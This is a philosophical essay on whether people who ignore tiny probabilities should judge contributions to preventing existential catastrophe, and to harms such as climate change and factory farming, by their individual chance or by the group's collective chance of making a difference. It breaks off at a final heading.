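# Team reasoning, group agency and the collective probability of preventing an existential catastrophe

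## One person's chance and the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Possible causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence, climate change and asteroid impacts. Many people work or give money to make such an event less likely. Hardly any of them will individually determine whether it happens, but together they may lower its probability by an amount that most people would take seriously. Philosophers disagree about whether a single contributor may appeal to that joint effect when deciding what to do.

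In the theory of team reasoning, a person asks what "we" should do and then does her part. Other writers appeal to the duties of groups, to organizations that act in their own right, to rules that everyone could follow, or to the correlation between one person's choice and the choices of people who think as she does. All of them have to deal with two quantities. The marginal probability is the chance that one person's contribution decides whether the catastrophe happens, given what others do. The collective success probability is the amount by which a specified group's contributions together lower the probability of catastrophe.

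On the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A tiny chance of an extremely valuable outcome can therefore outweigh a near-certain benefit. In the stock example, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying, but if she maximizes expected value she has to pay him, because he can always raise the promise until paying has the higher expected value.

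One way to refuse is probability discounting, which means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making practical decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). There is no agreed threshold. Kosonen's Oxford philosophy thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), collects some proposals. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 dies on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton, who thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He treats fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as something that will not happen, and his threshold lies between the chance of fifty tails and the chance of fifty-one.

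### Shivani's $10,000

*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, defends the view that effects on the far future matter most. It uses the example of a donor named Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it in whatever way would most improve the world. Kosonen uses the same example and gives Shivani four options. She can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and save 2.5 lives in expectation, at a little over $4,000 a life, or she can pay for work on AI safety, pandemic prevention or asteroid detection.

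The AI figure is based on the assumptions that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. The absolute reduction is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani has one hundred-thousandth of the billion. If every dollar buys the same reduction, her marginal probability of preventing the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, and 100,000 gifts like hers have a collective success probability of 1 in 100,000.

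These inputs, from 2021 and 2022, are illustrative, not measured. The 0.1% is deliberately low. The median answer in the survey of AI experts that Kosonen cites was 5%, for a catastrophe at any date. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, reports a 2023 forecasting study in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) exchanged arguments at length and still disagreed. The median specialist put human extinction before 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Those numbers cover every cause of extinction, so they do not simply replace the 0.1%. Tarsney also warns that estimates of how much risk a given sum of money removes are rarer and involve more guesswork than estimates of the risk itself.

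Better inputs would change both of Shivani's figures but not the ratio between them, which depends only on how many gifts make up the programme. If the AI risk is 5% and everything else stays the same, the billion dollars reduces the risk by 1 in 2,000 and her own gift reduces it by 1 in 200 million, so the ratio is still 100,000.

### The No Difference Argument

A discounter could tell Shivani to buy bednets instead of trying to reduce existential risk, because one person is so unlikely to affect whether a catastrophe occurs that she should ignore the possibility. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. The discounter divides the possibilities into three states of the world, according to what Shivani's gift changes.

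- An AI-driven catastrophe happens whether or not Shivani gives (probability about 0.001).
- A catastrophe happens if she does nothing and does not happen if she gives (probability 10⁻¹⁰).
- No catastrophe happens, whatever she does (probability about 0.999).

If her threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the middle state. In the other two states, giving to AI safety has the same result as doing nothing. Bednets save lives in every state, so giving to bednets is the better option.

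This argument depends heavily on how the possibilities are sorted. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that someone who works on existential risk, like someone who votes, faces a small difference between probabilities that are usually not small themselves. Catastrophe has an appreciable chance of happening if she acts and almost exactly the same chance if she does not, and neither catastrophe nor its absence is improbable enough to ignore. The tiny probability appears only when one classifies the possibilities by her effect on them, and Tarsney thinks an agent should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not how much of it was her doing. Kosonen makes a related objection that there is no obvious reason to prefer the three-way division to finer ones, and if one divides finely enough (a catastrophe on this day, by that route), every state falls below the threshold.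 She grants that a discounter might find a principled division or put the argument another way, so she does not rest her case on this reply.

### Where the threshold has to fall

Suppose the discounter keeps the three states. Whether she compares her own chance or the group's chance with the threshold then matters only if the threshold lies between the two. If both chances exceed it, the possibility counts either way, and if both fall short, she discounts it either way.

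Kosonen's other two causes show how much this matters. For pandemics, she starts from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over a century and assumes that spending $250 billion would reduce that risk by 1%. For asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, she multiplies a 1 in 150 million chance of a collision this century by a 1% chance that the collision kills everyone, which gives 1 in 15 billion. She assumes that a search costing $1.2 billion would reduce this risk by 5%. The table applies two thresholds to her inputs, Monton's and a stipulated one of 1 in a million.

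| Cause | Shivani's $10,000 | Whole programme | Threshold of one in a million | Monton's threshold (5 in 10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10⁵ ($1 billion) | gift too small, programme counts | both count |
| Pandemic prevention | about 2 in 10¹⁴ | about 5 in 10⁷ ($250 billion) | both too small | both count |
| Asteroid detection | about 3 in 10¹⁷ | about 3 in 10¹² ($1.2 billion) | both too small | gift too small, programme counts |

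With Monton's threshold, then, Shivani's gift to AI safety counts even without considering the group. She needs the group for asteroid detection, where her own chance of preventing a catastrophe is about eighteen times too small, but the whole programme's chance is several thousand times the threshold. The pattern is reversed for someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, because considering the group makes the AI gift count but not the other two. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, even the billion dollars for AI safety has too small a chance to count.

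Screening on one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe seems odd, since that chance depends on how much the person can give. By the same arithmetic, one person giving about $180,000 to asteroid detection would reach Monton's threshold, but none of eighteen people giving $10,000 each would, even though together they would pay for the same telescopes.

Some people will think even the group's probability is too small to act on. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the example of a choice that might seem fanatical is spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people. The collective probability is higher than the individual one, but whether it is high enough depends on a threshold that each person who discounts small probabilities has to defend separately.

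### Screening and weighing

Two questions are easily confused here. The screening question is whether a chance of success is large enough to count at all. The weighing question is how much a contribution that does count is worth, compared with what it requires and with the alternatives.

An expected-value maximizer counts even tiny probabilities. She multiplies 10⁻¹⁰ by the number of lives at stake and compares the product with the 2.5 lives that the bednets would save. The AI gift comes out ahead if the far future holds more than 25 billion lives in expectation. Kosonen calculates that 87,000 more years with 11 billion people alive at a time would contain about 12 trillion lives, which makes the gift worth about 1,200 of them. The group's chance of success gives her no new reason to donate, at least where each gift adds the same amount to it, because the whole programme multiplies both the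 cost and the benefit by 100,000.

The discounter has to answer both questions, because answering one doesn't answer the other. Suppose she decides that 1 in 100,000 is the right probability to compare with her threshold, and it exceeds the threshold. That doesn't mean her own $10,000 is worth a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk. If all 100,000 donors credited themselves with the full reduction, they would count it 100,000 times.

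One might also doubt that the group's probability should be used even for screening. A reader commenting on a *Summary* of the working-paper version of Kosonen's chapter asked why a utilitarian should care about the collective probability at all. Shivani can choose whether she gives, but not whether 100,000 people give, so the probability of success if they all do is not a feature of any option she has. I think this is the hardest objection for a defender of the group's standpoint to answer, because they must explain why a probability that belongs to no available act should affect which act to choose.

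### Thirty million defence systems

Kosonen's own test case, Asteroid, doesn't require guesses about budgets. An asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and one will probably succeed if enough of them try. Each attempt has a small downside. Kosonen doesn't specify the numbers, so this example uses 30 million systems, each controlled by a different person and each with a 1 in 10 million chance of stopping the asteroid. It assumes that the asteroid hits unless at least one system works, and that the chances are independent (a flaw common to all the systems would change the calculation).

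Suppose *N* systems independently try to prevent a catastrophe, and each succeeds with probability *p*. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is about 95% when *p* = 10⁻⁷ and *N* = 30 million.

One more attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and every other attempt fails. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of success and *k* others try, one more adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ to the group's chance of preventing the catastrophe, an amount that shrinks as *k* grows.

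| Others who try | Chance of success without her | What her attempt adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 in a billion (1 in 10 million) |
| 1 million | about 10% | about 90 in a billion |
| 10 million | about 63% | about 37 in a billion |
| All 29,999,999 | about 95% | about 5 in a billion |

Unlike Shivani's dollars, which each add the same amount, an attempt adds less when others are also trying. With 8 billion lives at stake, an expected-value maximizer values her attempt at 800 lives if she is alone and at about 40 if everyone else is trying. She launches in both cases, provided she gives up little by doing so.

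A discounter with a threshold of one in a million does not launch in either case. Her attempt adds at most 1 in 10 million to the chance of stopping the asteroid, so she ignores the possibility that it makes the difference and counts only what she would give up by launching. If the other 29,999,999 people reason the same way, nobody launches and the asteroid hits, although any eleven of the systems together would have had a chance of stopping it above the threshold. Derek Parfit called cases with this structure Each-We Dilemmas. Kosonen responds with a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making, which requires each person to consider whether the group's chance is negligible before dismissing her own.

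## Why ignoring tiny individual chances defeats a group

Collective Difference-Making is part of a dilemma that Kosonen poses for anyone who ignores tiny probabilities. Her argument has four premises.

1. In Asteroid, people who ignore their own tiny chances of success all do nothing, and the asteroid hits.
2. A discounter can avoid that result only by accepting Collective Difference-Making.
3. If Collective Difference-Making is correct, a discounter should not dismiss work on existential risk, because the people who do it have a non-negligible chance of success together.
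4. If Collective Difference-Making is implausible, so is discounting, because it leads people into Each-We Dilemmas.

Kosonen concludes that discounting gives no reason to dismiss this work, whichever way one judges the principle.

The first premise describes a stranger failure than the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people do badly because each looks after himself. The operators in Asteroid are impartial, want the same thing and accept the same moral theory, yet they choose options that, taken together, are worse by that theory's standard. A common solution to collective action problems doesn't help them. Parfit and others argue that a vote can be worth casting despite its minuscule chance of deciding an election, because it would affect millions of people if it did. A discounter treats that chance as zero, so the number of people affected makes no difference to her.

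The second premise is stronger than Kosonen needs. A discounter could ignore improbable outcomes instead of small chances of making a difference. Suppose an operator ignores any outcome with a chance below one in a million. If she expects nobody else to launch, her attempt gives the Earth a 1 in 10 million chance of survival, so she ignores that chance and does nothing. If she expects at least ten others to launch, both survival and collision are probable enough to count, and she can weigh her attempt at its full expected value. She only has to expect that others will try, so she needs no principle about groups. Under the same rule, Shivani's gift to AI safety would also count, because an AI catastrophe is probable enough.

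Kosonen has a second case for discounters of this kind, with many asteroids and a defence system that can target only one of them. Suppose 30 million asteroids each have an independent 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the Earth. If nobody acts, the probability that at least one will hit is about 95%, but each operator ignores the 1 in 10 million chance that hers will. She can do this if she treats a hit by her own asteroid as a separate outcome, but not if the outcome is simply that something hits the Earth. Some discounters may therefore avoid the problem in both cases without Collective Difference-Making, but only by a method that also counts work on existential risk.

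The third premise holds only for risks where the group's chance is above the threshold, and Kosonen accepts that there may be risks that people cannot affect even by acting together.

The argument doesn't establish Collective Difference-Making itself. Someone who finds the principle absurd can stop ignoring small probabilities and give to AI safety because of its expected value. The dilemma removes an objection to AI safety work, but it gives a person a reason to consider the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe only if she wants to keep ignoring small probabilities.

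### Lowering the threshold or pooling the chances

Kosonen offers two readings of the principle. On the first, people choose a threshold low enough that Each-We Dilemmas don't arise. In Asteroid, one more attempt raises the group's chance of success by *p*, the attempt's own chance of success, multiplied by the chance that all the others fail. If operators keep joining as long as one more attempt adds at least the threshold, *t*, they stop when the chance that everyone fails has dropped to *t*/*p*, so the group's chance of success levels off at about 1 − *t*/*p*. With *p* at 1 in 10 million, a threshold of 1 in 20 million gives the group a 50% chance of success, and a threshold of 1 in 100 million gives it 90%. All 30 million operators launch only if the threshold is below about 5 in a billion.

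Even that threshold is low enough only for this case. Thirty billion systems with a 1 in 10 billion chance each would defeat people who use it, and Shivani's own chance of preventing an AI catastrophe also falls below it. The same problem arises for any threshold above zero, given a large enough group with small enough individual chances. Only a threshold of zero is safe in every case, and someone who uses that threshold isn't a discounter.

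The second reading keeps the same threshold but has people compare a different probability with it. Each person evaluates the choices of all the agents as if she faced them one after another, and nobody discounts if the total probability is above the threshold. The operators launch because the total probability, 95%, is above the threshold of one in a million.

Pooling is better than lowering the threshold because it distinguishes Asteroid from Pascal's Mugging. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance that the mugger has magical powers. If 30 million people pay him, the chance that any of them receives the happy days is still 1 in 10 million, because either he has the powers or he doesn't. In Asteroid, the operators' chances are independent, so they accumulate. A person who looks only at her own chance sees the same number in both cases, so no threshold will make her launch and also refuse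 the mugger.

But Kosonen leaves much of this reading undeveloped. It isn't clear whether other people only have to face similar choices or whether enough of them also have to act. Suppose an operator knows that the other 29,999,999 have decided to stay at home. If it is enough that they face the choice, she has to launch alone and make the sacrifice for a 1 in 10 million chance. One also has to decide who belongs to the group and how many small-probability choices its members face, though nobody knows that number. Kosonen describes how this can become circular. Suppose a person thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face choices like hers. She turns out to be right whether she ignores that possibility or takes it seriously, because ignoring it leaves her with a small group and taking it seriously gives her a huge one.

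### Rio and Renzo

People can defeat themselves collectively without ignoring any probabilities. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) consider agents who are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves. Such an agent would rather do a fixed amount of good for certain than gamble on doing the same amount on average. One of their examples is Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. She believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but the chance that her money prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion, so she prefers a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. Someone who is cautious about how the world goes, rather than about their own impact, might well give more weight to preventing extinction, although Greaves and colleagues say this can go either way.

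To show what this does to a group, they describe two agents, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose an intervention called Safe or one called Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain and does a small harm equivalent to losing *x* lives. Risky saves either no lives or four, with equal probability. The two risky interventions are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both agents choose Risky, one saves four people and the other saves nobody. The table gives the total good in lives. Where there are two values, each has a probability of one half.

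| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 4 − 2*x* | 2 − *x* or 6 − *x* |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 2 − *x* or 6 − *x* | 4 |

Each agent would save two lives on average with Risky and does slightly less good with Safe. But if *x* is small enough, an agent who dislikes risk in his own contribution prefers Safe, whatever the other one does. For example, if his utility is the square root of the good he does, Risky has an expected utility of ½ × √4 = 1, and Safe has a utility of √(2 − *x*), which is higher whenever *x* is below 1. If *x* is one half, Rio and Renzo both choose Safe and together do three lives' worth of good. If both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four people for certain, and only which agent saved them would have been left to chance.

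Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat, and they define it using two technical terms. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if nobody would prefer to change her own action while everyone else's stays the same. One profile statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some state with positive probability. A group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat if, in some decision problem where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the states, every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated by another profile. For Rio and Renzo, choosing Safe together is the only equilibrium, and choosing Risky together dominates it.

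Asteroid does not quite meet this definition, because all 30 million attempts could fail, in which case it would have been better not to make them. Suppose instead that there are 10 million systems, that exactly one of them works, and that nobody knows which. Each operator has a 1 in 10 million chance of controlling the working system, however many others launch. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody launches, and the asteroid hits in every state. If they all launched, they would stop it in every state, which is better as long as the catastrophe would be worse than the total cost of the launches. Discounters who consider only their own chances are therefore subject to strong collective defeat too.

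Expected-utility maximizers are not defeated as a group in this way if they share the same credences and the same utility function, one that assigns higher utility to better outcomes. The proof takes three steps.

1. Because they agree about probabilities and utilities, they all assign the same expected utility to any given profile. Take a profile *A* for which this value is as high as possible.
2. If one member changes her action while the others keep to *A*, the result is another available profile, so its expected utility is no higher than that of *A*. Nobody has a reason to change, so *A* is a Nash equilibrium.
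3. Suppose a profile *B* statewise dominated *A*. *B* would have at least as much utility in every state and more in a state with positive probability, so its expected utility would be higher than that of *A*. But no profile has a higher expected utility than *A*, so nothing dominates it.

So there is always at least one equilibrium that no other profile dominates. The theorem doesn't cover Rio and Renzo, because each assigns utility to his own contribution and so they rank the same outcomes differently.

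The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people will reach the good equilibrium. Greaves and colleagues describe two friends, Malin and Jill, who want to have lunch together and both prefer curry to pizza. Each expects the other to go to the pizza restaurant, so they both go there. Neither can do better by changing her own plan alone, so maximizing expected utility does not get them to the curry restaurant.

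Greaves and colleagues infer from strong collective defeat that preferences like Rio's are not truly benevolent, though they admit that the inference isn't conclusive. In one of their own cases, two people care only about the total number of lives saved. One is averse to risk in that total and the other is neutral, and they too end up with a dominated result. Concern with one's own contribution is therefore only one source of strong collective defeat.

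### From one driver to many donors

Defenders of discounting already pool some choices. Kosonen reports that Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith think a person should evaluate her own relevantly similar choices together, and should not discount if their total probability exceeds the threshold.

Seatbelts show why people who ignore tiny probabilities need to consider their choices together. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying in a car at about one in a million for every 500 miles, or 2 in a billion per mile. A driver who ignores risks below 1 in 10 million and decides before each mile whether to fasten her belt will never fasten it, although she would if she considered the 500 miles as one trip. Over 500,000 miles, her risk of dying comes to about 1 in 1,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 forum post in defence of discounting, recommends that she add up the risk and adopt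 a policy for the total. The post applies the same reasoning to a $10 donation, which may reduce existential risk by a negligible amount but can count as part of humanity's spending of a trillion dollars.

The driver controls her own future choices about wearing a seat belt, but the donor doesn't control what other people give. Kosonen notes that Monton and Smith assume rational agents can commit themselves to future choices. If the driver resolves to wear a belt for the rest of her life and keeps to it, her decision brings about the whole reduction in risk. That policy is one of her options, and its chance of saving her life is well above the threshold below which she ignores chances. A donor who gives $10 doesn't commit the rest of the trillion dollars. If pooling one person's choices is justified only because she can commit to them, the justification doesn't extend to the choices of many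 people.

Commitment may not be the whole justification, though. A driver who knows she can't bind her future self still seems to be making a mistake if she never wears a seatbelt. One explanation is that every mile puts the same life at risk. The operators' attempts also affect a single outcome, so on this explanation they should be considered together even though nobody controls them all. The explanation would not justify pooling seatbelt decisions across the world's population. Someone who will ride in a car for only one mile in her life isn't any safer because a billion other people wear belts, and it would be odd if their number affected whether she should wear one. A shared outcome is a better basis for extending the analogy to existential risk than a resemblance between choices, but it rests on an intuition about the driver that a strict discounter may not share.

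### The case for judging by one's own chance

A defender of the individual standard can accept every number in Asteroid and still deny that any operator made a mistake. No operator could make everyone launch, and her own attempt adds almost nothing to the chance of success, whatever the others do. The thirty million people have a reason to make a joint plan, but it doesn't follow that any one of them has a reason to launch without one.

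The same defender can also ask why it matters what would happen if everyone followed a theory, since nobody chooses what everyone follows. Hardly any theory would succeed in every conceivable case in which everyone adopted it. For example, if a machine punished people for maximizing expected value, everyone who followed that theory would do badly by its own standard.

Greaves and colleagues give a partial answer by asking what causes a failure. They describe two friends who miss each other at lunch because each is wrong about which restaurant the other will choose. Nobody would blame the friends' preferences. But in the version of Asteroid with one working system, each operator will still prefer not to launch even if they all know exactly what the others will do, agree on every probability and can talk for as long as they like. The only thing left to blame is how they treat small chances.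 Someone can still insist that she is responsible only for her own options, but it is hard for her to blame the result on bad luck or poor communication.

She might reply that the group should change people's options. Anyone who controls eleven of the original 30 million systems has a chance of success above one in a million, and so by the individual standard should launch. A government could take over the systems or require their owners to use them. But somebody has to get the government to act, and a citizen who votes or campaigns for this usually has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. The reply therefore works only if someone, such as a minister or a large funder, already has a big enough chance.

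Lundgren and Kudlek (2024) make what they call a difference-maker argument about the far future. According to a summary of their paper in the forum post *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, they argue that the far future is relevant to a moral decision only if considering it leads to a different choice. They think the interests of people alive now and the next few generations make the importance of avoiding existential risks clear. Their argument is about whether the far future changes a moral verdict, not whether a particular donor makes a difference to a catastrophe, so it doesn't support judging a donation by the donor's own chance of preventing one.

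Multiplying Shivani's 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe by the 8 billion people alive today gives 0.8 expected lives saved, fewer than the 2.5 she would save with bednets. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, her gift would save 40 lives in expectation. So the interests of people alive today may justify her gift if she maximizes expected value, depending on the size of the risk. They don't justify it if she discounts tiny probabilities, because she then ignores her chance of success however many lives are at stake.

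### Counting collectively or giving up discounting

If collective defeat is a good objection to ignoring one's own tiny chances, the simplest remedy is to stop ignoring them. Expected-value maximizers launch in Asteroid without considering the group's probability, as long as launching requires little sacrifice. Both readings of Collective Difference-Making also tend toward not discounting small chances. Lowering the threshold to cover every possible group reduces it to zero, and Kosonen concedes that if people pool the choices of enough agents, they may rarely discount anything. Greaves and colleagues notice a similar tendency with risk aversion. Rio and Renzo would choose well if they were averse to risk in the difference they make together. But one can then ask why the group should include only them and not everyone, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that this leads back to caring about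 how good the world is.

A discounter who learns from the seatbelt example to consider the whole series of choices may also end up without a threshold. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the larger series that a moral decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Kosonen's thesis examines another problem for discounters, who risk accepting a sure loss in some sequences of trades. Tarsney argues that a general refusal to pursue tiny chances of vast goods conflicts with three very plausible principles.

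The mugger case still supports discounting. Unlike an expected-value maximizer with no upper limit on utility, a discounter who pools independent chances can refuse the mugger and still launch at the asteroid. Someone who is very confident that the mugger should get nothing therefore has a reason to accept Collective Difference-Making rather than give up her threshold.

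## Climate change and consumer choices: reasons to act when one act seems to change nothing

People face a milder version of the operators' choice in the invented Asteroid case whenever they drive a car or buy food. In an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, someone takes a gas-guzzling SUV for a Sunday afternoon drive. Many millions of car journeys contribute to climate change, but this one seems to make no difference to the climate, and Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the drive isn't wrong. A shopper can reason the same way about buying a factory-farmed chicken. If everyone stopped buying chickens, farms would stop raising them, but no farmer is likely to notice the loss of one customer.

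The causal inefficacy problem is how to find a reason to act when one act seems to make no difference to a harm that many acts produce together. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, points out that if one person changes nothing by leaving the car at home, it is hard to see what reason she has to do it, let alone a duty.

The problem is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They object to pollution and factory farming because of what happens when many people take part, but they have no grounds for condemning an act that makes nothing worse.

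### Kagan's chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that each of these acts does make a difference in expectation. He grants that a butcher doesn't telephone the farm every time a customer buys a chicken. But the butcher has to keep some track of his sales, or he would run out of chickens or be left with rotting ones. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25 and he orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. The argument then has four steps.

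1. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 triggers an order, and the farm raises and slaughters 25 more chickens.
2. A shopper doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order.
3. The expected effect of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken.
4. If a chicken suffers more than she enjoys eating it, buying one does more harm than good in expectation, so she shouldn't buy it.

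The size of the crate doesn't change the result. If the butcher orders *T* chickens at a time, the shopper has a 1 in *T* chance of adding *T* chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

Kagan later corrects the idea that only the 25th customer matters. If exactly 50 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates. He would have ordered one if any of the 50 had stayed away, so all 50 made a difference. If 67 people buy chickens, he also orders two crates, but he would have done the same for 66, so none of the 67 made a difference. The shopper's chance of making a difference is therefore the chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, which she should again put at 1 in 25 if she has no special information.

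Dividing the harm equally among the buyers would also make each responsible for one chicken, but Kagan rejects that way of counting. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If they share the credit equally, each has saved five lives, so the fifth person would seem justified in joining the other four, even if she could instead have saved someone elsewhere who will now die.

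Kagan's own method depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. If a reliable informant tells her that exactly 66 others will buy them today, she knows that her purchase won't change the order. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to her buying one, unless it encourages other people to do the same.

### Differences that nobody can feel

Some harms don't seem to have a trigger. Kagan adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch increases the current by too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause him agony. If no switch changes how he feels, the expected harm of flipping one is zero.

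Kagan denies that such a case is possible. Suppose we ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If he can never tell one setting from the next, he must give the same answer each time, so he will still say no when all thousand switches are on. But by then he is in agony, so his answer must change at some point, which means that at least one switch makes a difference he can feel.

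Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). By her own account, she argues there that an act sometimes has no chance of making a difference. Hedden reports in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that Nefsky accuses Kagan of simply dismissing the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing nearly all of them does. The steps from no pain to agony have the same structure, and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such reasoning.

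Hedden reaches Kagan's conclusion without relying on the victim's answers. If one setting is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be no more painful than the first. Since the last is more painful, at least one switch must change the amount of pain, even if the victim can't detect the change. This won't satisfy someone who thinks pain matters only when a person can notice the difference, but Hedden sees no reason to give the victim's judgment about his pain priority over the pain itself.

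Hedden concedes one gap. Two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equally good. A long series of outcomes could then get worse overall even though no single step makes things worse. He thinks consequentialists can still condemn most of the acts in question if they adopt a suitable theory of choice for such cases. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post replying to Nefsky, takes the simpler view that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large ones, and that the expected utility is about the same either way.

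Nefsky's further objection applies even if every act has some chance of making a difference. Asker (2023), in a paper also called *The problem of collective impact*, explains it with a case adapted from Parfit and Nefsky. Ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand others each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the thirsty people. One pint gives each thirsty person an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Some drop may trigger slight relief for somebody, but Nefsky thinks the expected benefit could be so small that the donor's interest in keeping her water outweighs it.

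That seems wrong if the expected benefit of a pint equals the average benefit, because pouring it into the cart then relieves about as much thirst as giving it to one person in the desert. The objection is much stronger if a single contribution can be expected to do far less than the average.

### Slack in the supply chain

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) argues that this is the usual situation. In his main example, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and lets a neighbour have the rest cheaply as fuel for his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

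A purchase would add one T-shirt in expectation only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. The real chance is far lower, because the buyer matters only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a T-shirt that month. Budolfson gives no figure, but suppose sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a T-shirt. A bell curve probably understates the chance of such an unusual month, but even a chance a million times higher would be below 1 in 5,000.

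Budolfson thinks the meat trade works in a similar way. At every stage, some meat goes unsold and ends up in dog food or animal feed, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable. He also doubts that a triggered effect would be big enough to make up for its low probability. Even if one purchase somehow raised the price of cattle at a feedlot by a cent, ranchers who had already decided to invest in cattle would raise roughly as many as before. He therefore thinks the expected effect of buying meat is closer to zero than to the average effect.

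Hedden begins his repair by arguing that slack moves thresholds further apart but doesn't remove them. The wider the gap, the more animals are at stake when someone reaches a threshold. He agrees with Budolfson that a purchase is very unlikely to change anything. But expected value includes even very small probabilities, and a large enough effect can compensate for a small chance. A rancher who ignores a lower price this year has less to invest next year, and at the margin somebody may leave the business or decide not to enter it.

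The buyer also knows much less about the world's chicken supply than about Richard's T-shirts. Budolfson tells us how many T-shirts Richard sells and where his threshold is. Hedden thinks not even industry experts know where the chicken supply's long-run thresholds are, so someone who knows only that slack exists has little evidence that she is far from one. He accepts that this doesn't apply everywhere. Voters, for example, know from polls roughly how close an election is, and when one candidate is far ahead, a vote may have almost no chance of deciding the result.

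Budolfson and Hedden agree that no a priori argument can show that the expected effect always equals the average effect, so they disagree mainly about the evidence. Budolfson is right about a business like Richard's, which plans for a comfortable margin above its usual sales. Hedden's view seems more plausible in a market with many independent producers, since nobody arranges total supply so that demand stays away from the thresholds. His argument also doesn't require the expected effect to be a whole chicken. If the suffering of one factory-farmed chicken outweighs the enjoyment a hundred people get from their chicken dinners, an expected effect of one hundredth of a chicken is enough.

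### The expected harm of a Sunday drive

Budolfson argues that turning off the lights at home has almost no expected effect on how much electricity power plants produce, but a car's exhaust goes straight into the air, so drivers have less basis for claiming that their individual choices make no difference.

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler estimated how many deaths an extra ton of carbon dioxide causes. He added deaths from changes in temperature to a standard model of the economy and the climate, then calculated how many more people would die by 2100 if people emitted slightly more in 2020. His central estimate is one death for every 4,434 metric tons, about as much as three and a half average Americans emit in their lifetimes. His high estimate is one death for about 1,500 tons. His low estimate is below zero, meaning that an extra ton would slightly reduce the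 number of deaths. The estimates leave out deaths from other effects of climate change, such as floods and crop failures.

If the Sunday drive emits 30 kilograms, roughly what an SUV with poor fuel economy produces in 50 miles, the central estimate implies about 7 deaths per million such drives. That is small, but not obviously small enough to ignore for an afternoon's entertainment. The model doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because its smooth equations build in the assumption that a little more carbon dioxide does a little more harm. Someone who thinks that one drive has no effect will reject that assumption.

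### Helping without making a difference

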